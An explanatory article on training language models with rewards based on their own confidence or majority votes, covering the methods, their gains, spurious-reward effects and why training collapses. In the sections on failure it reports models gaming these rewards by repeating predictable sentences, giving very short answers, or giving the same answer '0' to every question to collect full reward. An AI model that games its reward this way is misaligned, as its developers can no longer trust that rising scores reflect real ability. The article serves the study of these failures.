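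The best test would set alignment in advance. *Supervised learning outperforms unsupervised learning only for categories of intermediate difficulty*, a preprint, reports an experiment in which 662 people learned categories of sounds. The researchers varied whether people got feedback and how well the categories matched the way people already heard the sounds. People learned more when alignment was better, with or without feedback. Because the researchers controlled the alignment, this result avoids the circularity.

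But feedback helped most with categories of intermediate difficulty, not those where alignment was worst. It made less difference for very easy or very hard categories. People presumably learned the easy ones without help, while a limited amount of feedback was not enough for the hardest. A poorly aligned learner may therefore need a lot of feedback, or a different kind. The preprint's summary describes more and less successful learning but does not mention people getting worse, so it supports the theory's claims about benefits better than its claims about harm.

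Experiments in which unlabelled items had no effect are harder to interpret. Gibson and colleagues list two, from 2009 and 2012. Bröker, Love and Dayan point out that such failures mostly come from tasks where people had to combine two features. Someone who attends to only one feature can't see clusters that depend on both, so she learns nothing from more examples.

Two other results complicate this explanation. Rogers, Kalish and colleagues (2010), in *Semi-supervised learning is observed in a speeded but not an unspeeded 2D…*, found that unlabelled items affected people only when they had to answer quickly. Time pressure does not make the items align better with the correct answers, although it may change which features people attend to. Patterson and Kurtz, in *Semi-supervised Learning with 2D Categories*, first trained people with feedback on a boundary that depended on two features,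 then had them sort unlabelled items that suggested a steeper or flatter boundary. Participants' answers shifted accordingly between tests given just before and just after the sorting. People can therefore learn from unlabelled items even when the boundary depends on two features. The training with feedback may have given them the alignment they needed.

### Measuring alignment before practice

Researchers can measure a group's alignment beforehand. Bröker, Love and Dayan let 14 people sort the objects without feedback and found that most sorted by body shape. From this they could predict that people with no feedback, or too little, would tend to practise the wrong rule. *Constructing concepts without feedback* notes that in many tasks of this kind, people prefer one way of sorting from the start and then keep it. Their first few answers could therefore be a useful measure of alignment.

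It is harder to measure how a particular person sees the items. Researchers often ask someone many times how similar two items are, then build a map of how she sees them. But these questions expose her to the items without feedback, so the measurement could change what she has learned. It also takes many trials, while participants in the experiment with artificial objects changed how they sorted within a few blocks. Researchers could instead use a neural network to approximate how people see the items, but this would describe a typical person better than a particular one.

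A few well-chosen items may be enough to check whether practice will help. While a person's overall accuracy was still above chance, her answers about the objects with conflicting clues showed which feature she was using and predicted, at least roughly, whether she would benefit from practice. But someone has to know the correct answers to pick such items, so a learner who has only her own confidence can't run this check on herself.

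## How are language models trained on their own confidence, and what did they gain?

Self-confidence training rewards a language model for being certain of its answers or for giving answers that agree with each other. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to two older ways of training classifiers. Entropy minimisation (2004) pushes a classifier towards definite predictions, and pseudo-labelling (2013) treats the classifier's confident predictions as correct.

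### One training step

The procedure is the same as for training on checked answers, except that an internal signal supplies the scores. The model again writes several answers to one question, and the software adjusts each score for the rest of the group:

adjusted score = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose four answers score 1.9, 1.5, 1.4 and 1.2. The average is 1.5 and the standard deviation about 0.25, so the adjusted scores are about +1.6, 0, −0.4 and −1.2. The software makes the tokens in the first answer more probable and those in the last two less probable.

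Two safeguards limit how much the model changes. A penalty discourages it from moving far from its original version, though some developers leave this out. Clipping removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set fraction, such as 20%, in one round of updates.

### Rewards for certainty

One family of rewards measures how definite the model's choice of each token was. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, introduced a method called Intuitor, which uses self-certainty. This measures how far the next-token probabilities are from uniform:

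self-certainty = average over the answer's tokens of [ −(1/V) × sum of ln(V × p) ]

V is the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary, p is the probability that a given token comes next, and the sum runs over all V tokens. If every token is equally likely, V × p is 1 for each and self-certainty is 0.

Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, used negative entropy in a method called RENT:

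negative entropy = average over the answer's tokens of [ sum of p × ln(p) ]

In *Confidence Is All You Need*, Li, Skripkin and colleagues (2025) measured a model's confidence by the probability of its whole answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. They called their method reinforcement learning via self-confidence (RLSC).

The table applies these measures to one step of an invented model that knows only four tokens.

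| Probabilities of the four tokens | Self-certainty | Negative entropy | Probability of the top token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 | −1.39 | 0.25 |
| 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.43 | −0.94 | 0.70 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 2.08 | −0.17 | 0.97 |
| 0.997, 0.001, 0.001, 0.001 | 3.80 | −0.02 | 0.997 |

All three measures rise together, but at different rates. Self-certainty nearly doubles between the last two rows, though the model's behaviour hardly changes, because this measure depends heavily on how little probability the model gives to unlikely tokens. Rewarding sequence probability favours short answers. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a three-token answer scores 0.73 and a thirty-token answer scores 0.04.

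None of these three rewards exactly measures the chance that the answer is correct. A model can give the result of a sum a high probability but split its probability between "so" and "therefore" as the first word, and that uncertainty lowers all three rewards. Prabhudesai and colleagues found that accuracy was most closely related to certainty about the last few tokens, where the final answer usually appears, and had little relation to certainty about the early tokens.

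### Rewards for agreement

The other family pays for giving the popular answer. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, developed test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the questions of a test without their answers. The model answers each question 64 times, and the most common answer becomes the pseudo-label:

reward = 1 if the answer matches the most common one, otherwise 0

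If five of eight answers are 12, two are 15 and one is 9, the average reward is 0.625. Subtracting this average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each 12 an adjusted score of +0.77 and each of the other answers −1.29.

The two families are closely related. Li and colleagues began with voting and asked how likely two independent answers are to be identical. If a model gives three answers with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the chance of a match is 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46. That chance rises as the model concentrates its probability on one answer, so rewarding agreement and rewarding probability both favor this concentration. According to He and colleagues, all these rewards work by sharpening, which concentrates a model's probability on the answers that were already most likely.

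*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two ways that voting can go wrong. The model's most likely answer may be wrong, or it may be right but lose the vote by chance in a small sample. Taking more samples fixes only the second problem. If a model gives the right answer 45% of the time and one particular wrong answer 55% of the time, a vote among 9 answers is right about 38% of the time, and a vote among 101 only about 16%. Wang and colleagues note that the first problem is generally impossible to detect without outside information. They made training more cautious on questions where the vote was unreliable, and their method matched or beat the strongest earlier voting method in 24 of 30 comparisons.

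*Rewarding the Journey, Not Just the Destination* (Xing, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines the two families. Its method gives more weight in the vote to answers that the model produced with steadier certainty, and reduces the reward if the most confident single answer disagrees with the winning answer.

Zuo and colleagues offer a reason why voting can work even when it often picks the wrong label. At the start of one run on questions from a hard competition, the majority answer was right on only 37% of questions, but 92% of the individual rewards were correct. The model's wrong answers varied so much that most did not match the wrong label either, so they correctly received no reward.

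This figure makes the reward look better than it is. Suppose the correct answer is 12 and the model answers 7, 7, 3, 5, 9, 12, 20 and 31. The vote picks 7, so both 7s are rewarded and the other answers, including 12, get no reward. Five of the eight rewards are still correct, because 3, 5, 9, 20 and 31 are wrong and should get no reward. But training on this question makes the model more likely to answer 7.

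Reinforcement learning tolerates random errors in its rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) describes a model that scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after researchers had reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. This tolerance doesn't help much when a vote determines the rewards, because the same popular mistake can win every time, so the errors are not random. If accuracy still improves on questions where the vote was wrong, the model has most likely learned better habits from questions where the vote was right.

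### What did the models gain?

The main experiments used open models with up to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The "B" in a model's name stands for billions. MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition math problems, and AIME is a much harder American school math competition that had 30 questions in 2024.

| Method | Model | Training questions | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
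| Intuitor (self-certainty) | Qwen2.5-3B | 7,500 other MATH problems | 54.4% → 61.2% | not reported |
| RENT (negative entropy) | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | the test questions | 76.2% → 82.3% | 11.0% → 27.0% |
| RLSC (sequence probability) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME 2024 | 51.4% → 72.6% | 13.3% → 26.7% |
| TTRL (majority vote) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | the test questions | 46.7% → 83.4% | 12.9% → 40.2% |

The rows do not show which reward is best, because the models and training questions differ. Zhao and colleagues made a fairer comparison by changing only the reward. On MATH-500, the models trained with correct answers and with majority votes both scored 63.6%, slightly more than the 61.2% for the model trained with self-certainty.

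On a programming test, however, training with self-certainty raised accuracy from 9.3% to 15.3%, although the training problems were all mathematics. Training with correct answers left it at 8.5%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that self-certainty rewards clear reasoning throughout, while an answer key rewards only the result. But the advantage in programming vanished when they made the penalty for moving away from the original model very small, and the two rewards hardly differed in models with 7 or 14 billion parameters.

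The gains in mathematics held up better in larger models. Training on self-certainty raised Qwen2.5-14B from 67.4% to 77.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.8% for training with correct answers. Training on majority votes raised Qwen2.5-32B from 55.8% to 83.2%. It also raised DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B, which had already been trained extensively in reasoning, from 51.7% to 69.2% on AIME.

One result suggests that training a model on its own majority answers does more than teach it to repeat them. In a study by He and colleagues, before this training, the majority answer from 1,024 votes by Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right on 50.8% of a set of competition problems. After training, the model's single answers were right 68.1% of the time. The votes can improve during training because the model keeps producing new ones.

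Models gained less on knowledge-heavy questions. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, six models' scores changed by between −1.4 and +4.9 points after TTRL. The models may have lacked the necessary knowledge, which agreement among their answers cannot supply. Multiple choice also limits the possible wrong answers, so the same one is more likely to recur and win the vote.

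Voting is even harder to use on open-ended tasks, because two good essays never match word for word. A variant described by He and colleagues groups answers by meaning and rewards each one according to the share of answers in its group. Certainty rewards don't require comparing answers. Qwen3-14B's score on AlpacaEval, in which another language model judges replies to general requests, rose from 29.2 to 40.1 after the model was trained on mathematics with self-certainty as the reward. This is encouraging, but a judge's preference is weaker evidence than an answer checked for correctness. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) lists an extension of voting to questions about images.

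It is unclear whether leading laboratories use rewards based on a model's own confidence. He et al. credit the progress of DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3 to training with checked answers.

### Would any reward have worked?

The most serious objection is that some models improve regardless of the reward. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model used in the RLSC and TTRL experiments, with five different rewards. Before training, it scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

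| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's majority answer | 27.1 |
| A wrong majority answer | 24.1 |
| Chance (a coin toss) | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the model must already have had most of the ability it seemed to gain. Shao and colleagues traced part of the gain to the model's use of Python. Before training, it wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. After training with random rewards, about 95% of its answers contained code. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, this change alone would have raised overall accuracy to about 59%, accounting for nearly half of the gain. Making the model begin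 its answers with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without any training.

In the later version of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the gain from random rewards to clipping, which limits how far an update can move a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token whose probability is 0.90 can rise to 1 but can fall only to 0.72, so random pushes tend to move it up. Likely tokens become likelier and the model repeats its usual patterns more often, so a random reward is not a neutral control. Without clipping, random rewards should cancel out, since each answer is as likely to gain as to lose, and accuracy in those runs rose or fell by chance.

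Some of the other gains look like repairs too. Li and colleagues say that the untrained model in their test often failed to function properly, and RLSC added 21 points within 20 training steps. Zuo and colleagues' results suggest the same. They divided MATH-500 into five levels of difficulty and trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on each separately. Before training, the model got 25.9% right on the easiest level and 22.3% on the hardest, and its answers to the easiest questions were the longest. If its mathematical ability had been the limit, it would have done much better on the easiest questions. After training, it got 71.2% of them right with answers about a quarter as long, probably because it had learned to stop rambling and finish.

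Qwen2.5 could also have memorised the answers during its original training. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that meaningless rewards lead the model to retrieve them. Shao and colleagues' results on newer questions are consistent with this. On AIME 2024, random rewards added 10.2 points and rewarding correct answers added 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose questions are too recent for the model to have seen, rewarding correct answers was clearly better, and the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. But Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, conclude that meaningless rewards can also help where the model has not seen the test, and that lowering entropy alone is not enough to improve a model.

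Prabhudesai and colleagues tested the format explanation by comparing RENT with a reward for correct formatting in six models on five tests. RENT did better in 25 of the 30 comparisons. They also tried the other rewards on one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Its average accuracy was 50.2% before training, 52.8% with either format or random rewards, 55.5% with self-certainty, 55.9% with majority voting and 57.7% with RENT. On these figures, about half to two-thirds of the gain from self-certainty or RENT depended on information from confidence, since format or random rewards produced the rest. RENT's lead over majority voting came entirely from the 30 AIME questions.

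In tests on other model families, Shao and colleagues found that meaningless rewards rarely helped Llama or OLMo models and sometimes harmed them, but TTRL often failed to help them too. Zuo and colleagues, however, report that TTRL raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500. The studies measured the model differently. Shao and colleagues put its accuracy before training at 36.8%, and Prabhudesai and colleagues put it at 49.6%. This 13-point difference in starting scores is almost as large as the disputed gain.

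Zhao and colleagues' result for OLMo-2 is easier to interpret because anyone can inspect that model's training data. Rewarding self-certainty raised its accuracy on MATH-500 from 30.2% to 37.2%, and rewarding correct answers raised it to 37.4%. When they gave Qwen2.5-3B random rewards instead, its performance fell sharply.

This seemed to limit the random-reward effect to a few unusual models, but a later experiment shows that it is more widespread. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training an early version of OLMo-2 with random rewards on questions made of random tokens. When the prompt still included an instruction to solve the maths problem and show the reasoning, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, the result was very different. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern.

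Training models on their own confidence therefore seems to work mainly by getting them to use knowledge they already have. Rewarding confidence helps more than rewarding at random, at least in the direct comparisons, but a large gain by one Qwen model on one test is poor evidence of how much more.

### Confident compared with what?

The group average has the same function as a person's expected confidence, but it covers only one question. In the experiment with symbols and scratch cards, the best-fitting average covered all the symbols. The effects of this difference are inferred from the formulas.

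Because models use a separate average for each question, they should cope better than people with a mixture of easy and difficult questions, which stopped people from improving in the experiment by Seitz and colleagues. Suppose two answers to an easy question have self-certainties of 2.1 and 2.0, and two answers to a hard question have 1.1 and 1.0. A learner that compared all four with a single expectation of 1.55 would strengthen both easy answers and weaken both hard ones. With separate averages, it would instead strengthen whichever answer to each question had the higher self-certainty.

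Comparing each answer only with the average for its own question also removes a protection against strengthening guesses. When people guess, they usually feel less certain than normal, which weakens the guess. When a model guesses at every answer to a question, some of those answers will still score above the question's average, and training will strengthen them. Dividing by the standard deviation makes this worse, because nearly identical scores then produce adjustments as large as those from clearly different scores.

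Voting even reinforces the winning answer more strongly when fewer answers agree on it. If three of eight answers agree and the other five are all different, each of the three gets an adjusted score of +1.29, compared with +0.38 for each of the seven when seven agree. The method in *What If Consensus Lies?* partly avoids this problem by rewarding the majority answer only when agreement is strong.

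RLSC subtracts no average, but it still compares answers because their probabilities must add up to 1. For the model that gives three answers with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, RLSC rewards all three. But in a simplified model with one adjustable number per answer, the average update strengthens only answers with a probability above 0.46, the mean probability of the sampled answers. The first answer therefore gains probability at the expense of the other two.

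The choice of baseline also determines when learning stops. A model's favourite answer stays above the group average as long as any other answer appears, and a person's favourite symbol is in a similar position while the cards stay covered. Under voting, training keeps reinforcing the favourite until every sampled answer is the same. Under certainty rewards, reinforcement can continue even then, because the scores are almost never exactly equal. This matters because accuracy can fall when training goes on for longer.

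## Why do the gains turn into losses when training goes on?

Within weeks of the first successes, researchers reported that self-confidence training can undo its own gains. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes models that learned from their own majority votes on three sets of mathematics problems. On two of the sets, they did about as well as models trained on the correct answers, and at best the training roughly doubled accuracy on new questions. But with longer training, accuracy could collapse while the reward kept rising. *No Free Lunch* (2025) also found early gains from several internal rewards, but little improvement in models already trained to follow instructions.

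He et al. followed the decline in the most detail. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, on about 17,000 competition problems and tested it on three other sets of competition problems. With majority votes as the reward, the model at first matched or beat a copy trained on the correct answers. Then its accuracy fell while the reward kept rising.

The rewards also became less accurate because the model's wrong answers became less varied. A wrong vote makes fewer rewards wrong when the wrong answers differ, but if all eight answers to a question are the same wrong number, all eight rewards are wrong.

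He and colleagues tested whether better settings would prevent the collapse by varying four settings for each of five rewards. Some settings had large effects. When the software made 64 small updates from each batch of answers instead of one, the voting model collapsed within 20 steps, because the votes no longer matched the model being updated. But even with the most stable settings, training still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems.

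### How each reward fails

The five rewards were majority voting, self-certainty, negative entropy, sequence probability and the average log-probability of the tokens the model wrote. They failed in different ways.

Sequence probability led to very short answers, as its formula would suggest. Negative entropy and average log-probability led to repetition. Both are averages over the answer, so a model can raise them by adding text that is easy to predict. Suppose an answer has 100 tokens with an average score of −0.50. If the model then repeats a sentence for 300 more tokens, each scoring −0.01, the average reward rises to −0.13 even though the reasoning is no better.

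Self-certainty and majority voting declined more slowly, and neither collapsed during the first pass through the problems. He et al. conclude that collapse is inevitable for all internal rewards. This goes somewhat beyond their results for self-certainty, where accuracy improved little but stayed fairly level however many answers the model wrote per question.

Wang and colleagues found a similar ranking. They trained five models on each of six tests and recorded final accuracy rather than peak accuracy. RENT, the method that rewards negative entropy, collapsed in 11 of the 30 cases, and ordinary majority voting collapsed in 3.

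Voting depends only on the final answer, so a model can't raise its reward by repeating sentences, but it can by giving the same answer to every question. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives two examples from Qwen2.5-3B after 846 steps of training on science questions. One question asked how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 grams of water, and the model's working reached the correct 68.4 grams. Another asked for the top speed of a wheel, and the working reached the correct formula. In both cases the model gave 0 as its final answer and received the full reward, because every other attempt also ended in 0.

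The model could evidently still do some of the science, but training had damaged the step from its working to its answer, which was the only part the reward measured.

### How a small lead becomes near-certainty

Suppose a model gives one wrong answer to a question 40% of the time, the right answer 35% of the time, and other answers the remaining 25%. The wrong answer wins the vote, so it gets a reward of 1, and all the others, including the right answer, get 0.

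He and colleagues analyse training as a series of rounds. In each round, the software seeks a high average reward, while a penalty of strength β discourages it from moving far from the model as it stood when the round began. The best compromise has an exact formula:

new probability = old probability × e^(reward/β) / total

Dividing by the total makes the new probabilities add up to 1. If β is 1, the formula multiplies the wrong answer's probability by e, or about 2.72, so 0.40 becomes 1.09. The other answers still add up to 0.60, so the total is 1.69. After dividing, the wrong answer has a probability of 64% and the right one 21%.

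| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 40% | 64% | 83% | 93% |
| Right answer | 35% | 21% | 10% | 4% |
| All other answers | 25% | 15% | 7% | 3% |

The model becomes almost certain of the wrong answer because that answer started five points ahead. If the first two figures had been swapped, the same three rounds would have taken the right answer to 93%. This is the sharpening that He and colleagues see behind all the internal rewards, and it closely resembles human self-reinforcement.

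He and colleagues prove that if the same answer keeps winning and every round makes some progress, its probability approaches 1. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) had already stated a similar result for majority voting. For most of the other rewards, He and colleagues only sketch a proof. Self-certainty needs separate treatment because an unlikely answer can also score highly on it.

Real training moves in the same direction as the formula, but in smaller steps. On four problems, the researchers drew 1,024 answers per step to make the votes reliable. The most common answer on each problem started with 7% to 15% of the votes, stayed the most common throughout, and had at least 98.5% after 50 steps.

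If the penalty always referred to the original model, the wrong answer in the example would stop at 64%. But when He and colleagues tried a penalty with a β of 0.005, it delayed the voting model's collapse by only about 40 steps. They suggest that the reward and the penalty pulled the model back and forth. A simpler explanation, based on the formula, may be that the penalty was too weak. With 1/β at 200, even a penalty tied to the original model would let the odds of the winning answer grow by a factor of e^200.

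### Can the right answer catch up?

The proof assumes that the same answer always wins, but in a small sample a different answer can win by chance. If the model in the example wrote only eight answers, and the 25% were too scattered to win, the right answer would win the first vote about 44% of the time. Winning a few votes by chance could put it ahead permanently.

Such reversals seem to be uncommon. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 problems from MATH-500, one at a time, for 100 rounds each, with average log-probability as the reward. On 22 of the problems, the answer the model gave when it always chose the most likely next token stayed right or stayed wrong while the model became more confident in it. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

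On the two problems that went from wrong to right, the model's usual answer was wrong at first, but the attempt with the highest reward among its eight was usually correct. Its confidence therefore separated right from wrong attempts on those problems, which is metacognitive sensitivity on a very small scale. On the problem that went from right to wrong, the attempt with the highest reward kept switching between correct and incorrect.

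Developers have tried to give the right answer a better chance by making the model explore, for example by rewarding unusual answers or sampling more randomly. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) proves that exploration which treats all answers alike preserves their order of popularity, so it can keep the right answer among the samples but cannot lift it above a more popular wrong one. In the experiments by He and colleagues, sampling more randomly kept the voting model stable for longer but lowered its best accuracy. Correcting a wrong majority takes other information, such as a way to mask wrong pseudo-labels or a tool that checks answers.

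### Larger votes make a wrong majority more secure

Drawing more answers does not correct a wrong majority either. For questions with two possible answers, Wang and colleagues express this as a simple rule. Let V be the chance that the sample's winner differs from the model's favourite answer:

chance of a wrong label = V if the favourite is right, or 1 − V if the favourite is wrong

A larger sample reduces V. If a model gives its favourite answer 60% of the time, their formula puts V at no more than 28% with 64 samples and 0.6% with 256. With 256 samples, almost no labels are wrong when the favourite is right, but at least 99.4% are wrong when the favourite is wrong, because the larger sample makes the right answer less likely to be chosen by chance.

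Both effects appear in experiments. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct on 83 competition problems, labels based on more answers varied less, and accuracy improved more steadily. In the longer runs by He and colleagues, models that wrote more answers per question collapsed sooner. Those that wrote 32 collapsed within 180 steps and those that wrote 16 within 220, while those that wrote eight or fewer finished the pass without collapsing.

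Wang and colleagues also describe a model whose majority answers, which served as its training labels, were almost all wrong from the start. Before training, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct had an accuracy of only 0.8% on the 30 AIME 2025 questions. As it trained on them, its answers came to agree almost completely and its accuracy fell to zero. Its growing certainty is more important than the drop in accuracy, because it had little accuracy to lose.

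### Why more problems can be worse

Sharpening alone does not explain why accuracy falls. If the model settled on its initial majority answer to each problem, it would get every problem right where that majority was right. Since the majority answer is usually more accurate than a single sampled answer, accuracy should rise and then level off. Accuracy can fall only if the majority answer changes from right to wrong on some problems, so training on one problem must change the answers to others.

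He and colleagues found good evidence for this by training the model on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems, always for 600 steps with 32 problems per step. Training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. The model saw each problem 600 times in the smallest set and about once in the largest, so too much practice on the same problems can't have caused the collapse.

They suggest that a small set changes the model only locally, just as someone might memorise 32 answers without changing how she does mathematics. After 600 steps, the model trained on 512 problems had moved about twice as far from its starting point as the one trained on 32. This describes the difference but does not explain why all the answers go wrong together.

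*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) proposes an explanation based on two kinds of parameters. Some affect a model's answer to one problem, while others shift its answers to all problems, for example toward short answers or a particular number. Suppose each training step uses 32 problems. Training then updates the parameters specific to a problem at every step if there are 32 problems in total, but only once every 16 steps if there are 512. It updates the shared parameters at every step in both cases.

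The outcome depends on whether the model becomes confident in a separate answer to each problem before a preference shared across problems dominates its answers. With few problems, it reaches that confidence before the shared parameters have changed much. Training on many problems takes it longer, which gives even a small shared preference time to become dominant.

### A shared push

Ding works this out for problems with two possible answers, which can be called yes and no. Each problem has a score, and a higher score makes "yes" more likely:

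score = the problem's own parameter + λ × shared parameter

The number λ is the strength of the coupling between problems. For each problem, the model gives three answers and the majority earns the reward. If p is the probability of "yes", the average push on the score is:

push = p × (1 − p) × (2p − 1)

The push is positive when "yes" is the favourite and negative when "no" is. If "yes" is the favourite in half of the problems and "no" is the favourite in the other half, to the same degree, their pushes on the shared parameter cancel. The table uses invented probabilities to show what happens if chance then shifts every score slightly towards "yes".

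| | Undecided model | Confident model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "yes" on two problems | 60% and 40% | 90% and 10% |
| Pushes | +0.048 and −0.048 | +0.072 and −0.072 |
| Probability of "yes" after the nudge | 62% and 42% | 91% and 11% |
| Pushes after the nudge | +0.057 and −0.039 | +0.067 and −0.076 |
| Combined push on the shared parameter | +0.018 | −0.009 |

In the undecided model, the nudge creates a further push towards "yes", which grows until the model may answer "yes" to everything. In the confident model, the combined push goes the other way and cancels the nudge. The switch between the two happens at a confidence of about 79%, where the push is strongest, at 0.096.

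From the two speeds in the race, Ding derives a critical number of problems, above which the model collapses:

critical number ≈ ln(1/δ) / [λ² × ln(0.096 / starting push)]

Here δ is the size of the chance imbalance that starts the process, and the starting push depends on the model's initial confidence. A numerator of about 2.6 fitted the simulations well. If λ is 0.1 and the model starts 62% sure of each answer, the starting push is 0.058 and the formula gives a critical number of roughly 500, compared with 536 in the simulations. Above that number, the reward rose to 99.9% while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, chance level.

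This is close to the threshold that He and colleagues found, but the match is not evidence for the theory, because λ was a setting of the simulation and nobody has measured it in a language model. The theory's more useful prediction is that halving λ should make the critical number about four times as large, and in the simulations it grew slightly more than that. The critical number also depended on starting confidence. It was 189 for a model that started at 54% confidence and 8,740 for one that started at 75%.

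Models that began at least 80% sure never collapsed in the simulations, even when Ding trained some of them ten times longer, and none of their answers changed. Their confidence also preserved their errors, so they stayed wrong on a fifth of the problems.

### Testing the theory in a small network

Ding then trained a small Transformer, the type of network that language models use, to determine whether the first three of six digits added up to more than the last three. After brief training with correct answers, it learned from majority votes alone.

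The ordinary version behaved much like the language models. In one set of runs that started from 82% accuracy, none of six collapsed with 16 problems, and all six did with 512 or more. Ding also built a version that processed each input twice, the second time with its two halves swapped, and subtracted one result from the other, so any change that favoured "yes" on every input cancelled out. None of its 168 runs collapsed. When Ding added back a parameter that shifted all the answers together, 335 of 336 runs collapsed at the two strongest settings.

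This is strong evidence that a shared direction can cause collapse, because Ding removed it and put it back while changing little else. The theory was less successful at predicting which runs would collapse. Predictions made from the network before training were right in 71% of cases, but always predicting collapse would have been right in 73%. According to the theory, one confident network should have been almost safe from collapse, but it collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. The predictions failed partly because the theory treats the coupling between problems as fixed, when it can change during training.

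To stop the network from collapsing into a single answer, Ding gave it a bonus for keeping its "yes" and "no" answers balanced across each batch. A large enough bonus prevented every collapse, but accuracy still fell to about chance. The network had become confident in an arbitrary rule that happened to give balanced answers. A developer who checked only whether the answers still varied would have missed the failure.

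Ding did not test a pretrained language model, and the theory does not obviously fit everything known about them. In Ding's simulations, drawing more answers per problem raised the critical number of problems, which should make collapse less likely. He et al. found that drawing more answers made collapse come sooner. These results could both be true, since the first concerns the number of problems and the second the number of training steps. Finding out would require an experiment that varies both in the same language model.

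Models can also collapse when trained on small sets. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, RENT made Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct collapse on the 83 competition problems, where its initial accuracy was 34.3%. The thresholds of 128 and 512 come from one model trained with majority votes, and may be quite different for other models or rewards.

### When wrong answers still help

Shared parameters can also spread improvements. He et al. picked six problems on which the model's best-rewarded answer was mostly wrong, and trained a separate copy of the model on each. The training strengthened the errors, but in every case the model went from wrong to right on the same two other problems. These two were a favourable choice, because they had also become right when the model trained on them directly, so its confidence was already a good guide on them.

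A second experiment used 32 problems on which the most common of 64 answers was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. After 100 steps, every label the model learned from was wrong, yet its accuracy on two other sets of competition questions improved. Shao and colleagues had seen a similar improvement when they rewarded wrong majority answers. In both cases the model probably learned general habits, such as finishing its answers properly, along with false answers to particular questions.

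Ding's theory includes this kind of benefit as a second coupling, in which the model's growing confidence in one answer also makes it more confident in its existing answers to other problems. If this coupling is strong enough, collapse does not occur, no matter how many problems there are. But in one of the networks, the coupling shrank from 0.42 to 0.07 times a problem's effect on itself during the first pass.

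Whether wrong votes do lasting harm may therefore depend on what the errors have in common. Errors that push the shared parameters in the same direction add up, while errors that push them in different directions partly cancel. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) studies when votes can replace checked answers by examining whether the errors in a batch have a shared component.

### Why some models last longer

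The same training can ruin one model quickly and leave another almost unharmed. With majority votes as the reward, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200. But another 1.5-billion-parameter model, already trained on DeepSeek-R1's worked solutions, still received correct rewards more than 80% of the time at the end of training. In He and colleagues' comparisons, larger models did not last longer. Qwen3-1.7B stayed stable longer than Qwen3-4B, and one 3-billion-parameter model lasted about 40 steps longer than its 8-billion-parameter version.

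According to *No Free Lunch*, models improve at first because they learn the right answer format, then get worse because training suppresses the uncertain linking words that help them reason. He et al. accept that training reduces uncertainty but doubt that this determines the outcome. If uncertainty protected reasoning, models that started with more of it should have lasted longer, but they collapsed sooner. Ding's theory predicts this result, since an undecided model amplifies a shared push.

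He and colleagues turned the differences into a test of how much a model can learn. They trained seven models on their own votes and recorded the step at which fewer than 1% of the rewards were correct. This happened between steps 14 and 195, depending on the model. Models that took longer to reach that point also gained more from ordinary training on correct answers. The test took less than a fifth as much computation as that training. The researchers say the test needs no correct answers, but judging whether a reward is correct requires them. A developer without an answer key would therefore need another sign of collapse.

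### Do people ever train for confidence itself?

Self-confidence training rewards a model for high confidence scores, so anything that raises the score becomes more likely, whether better reasoning, a shorter answer or a repeated sentence. No experiment described so far rewarded people in quite this way, and the comparisons here are inferences that neither group of researchers has drawn.

The nearest equivalent is the model of the tilt experiment, which also strengthens whatever led to unusual confidence. But the model can change only the connections between two detectors and two answers. Participants answered by pressing one of two buttons, so they could not become surer by shortening or repeating an answer. They also had much less time to drift, because each participant's training consisted of only 432 judgements. At He and colleagues' standard settings, with 64 problems per step and eight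 answers to each, 1,000 steps produce 512,000 answers.

Training can't raise a language model's confidence score without changing how the model answers, because the score comes from the same probabilities that produce its answers. Paying people to give high confidence ratings would not reproduce this, because they could move the slider to the top and judge the patches exactly as before.

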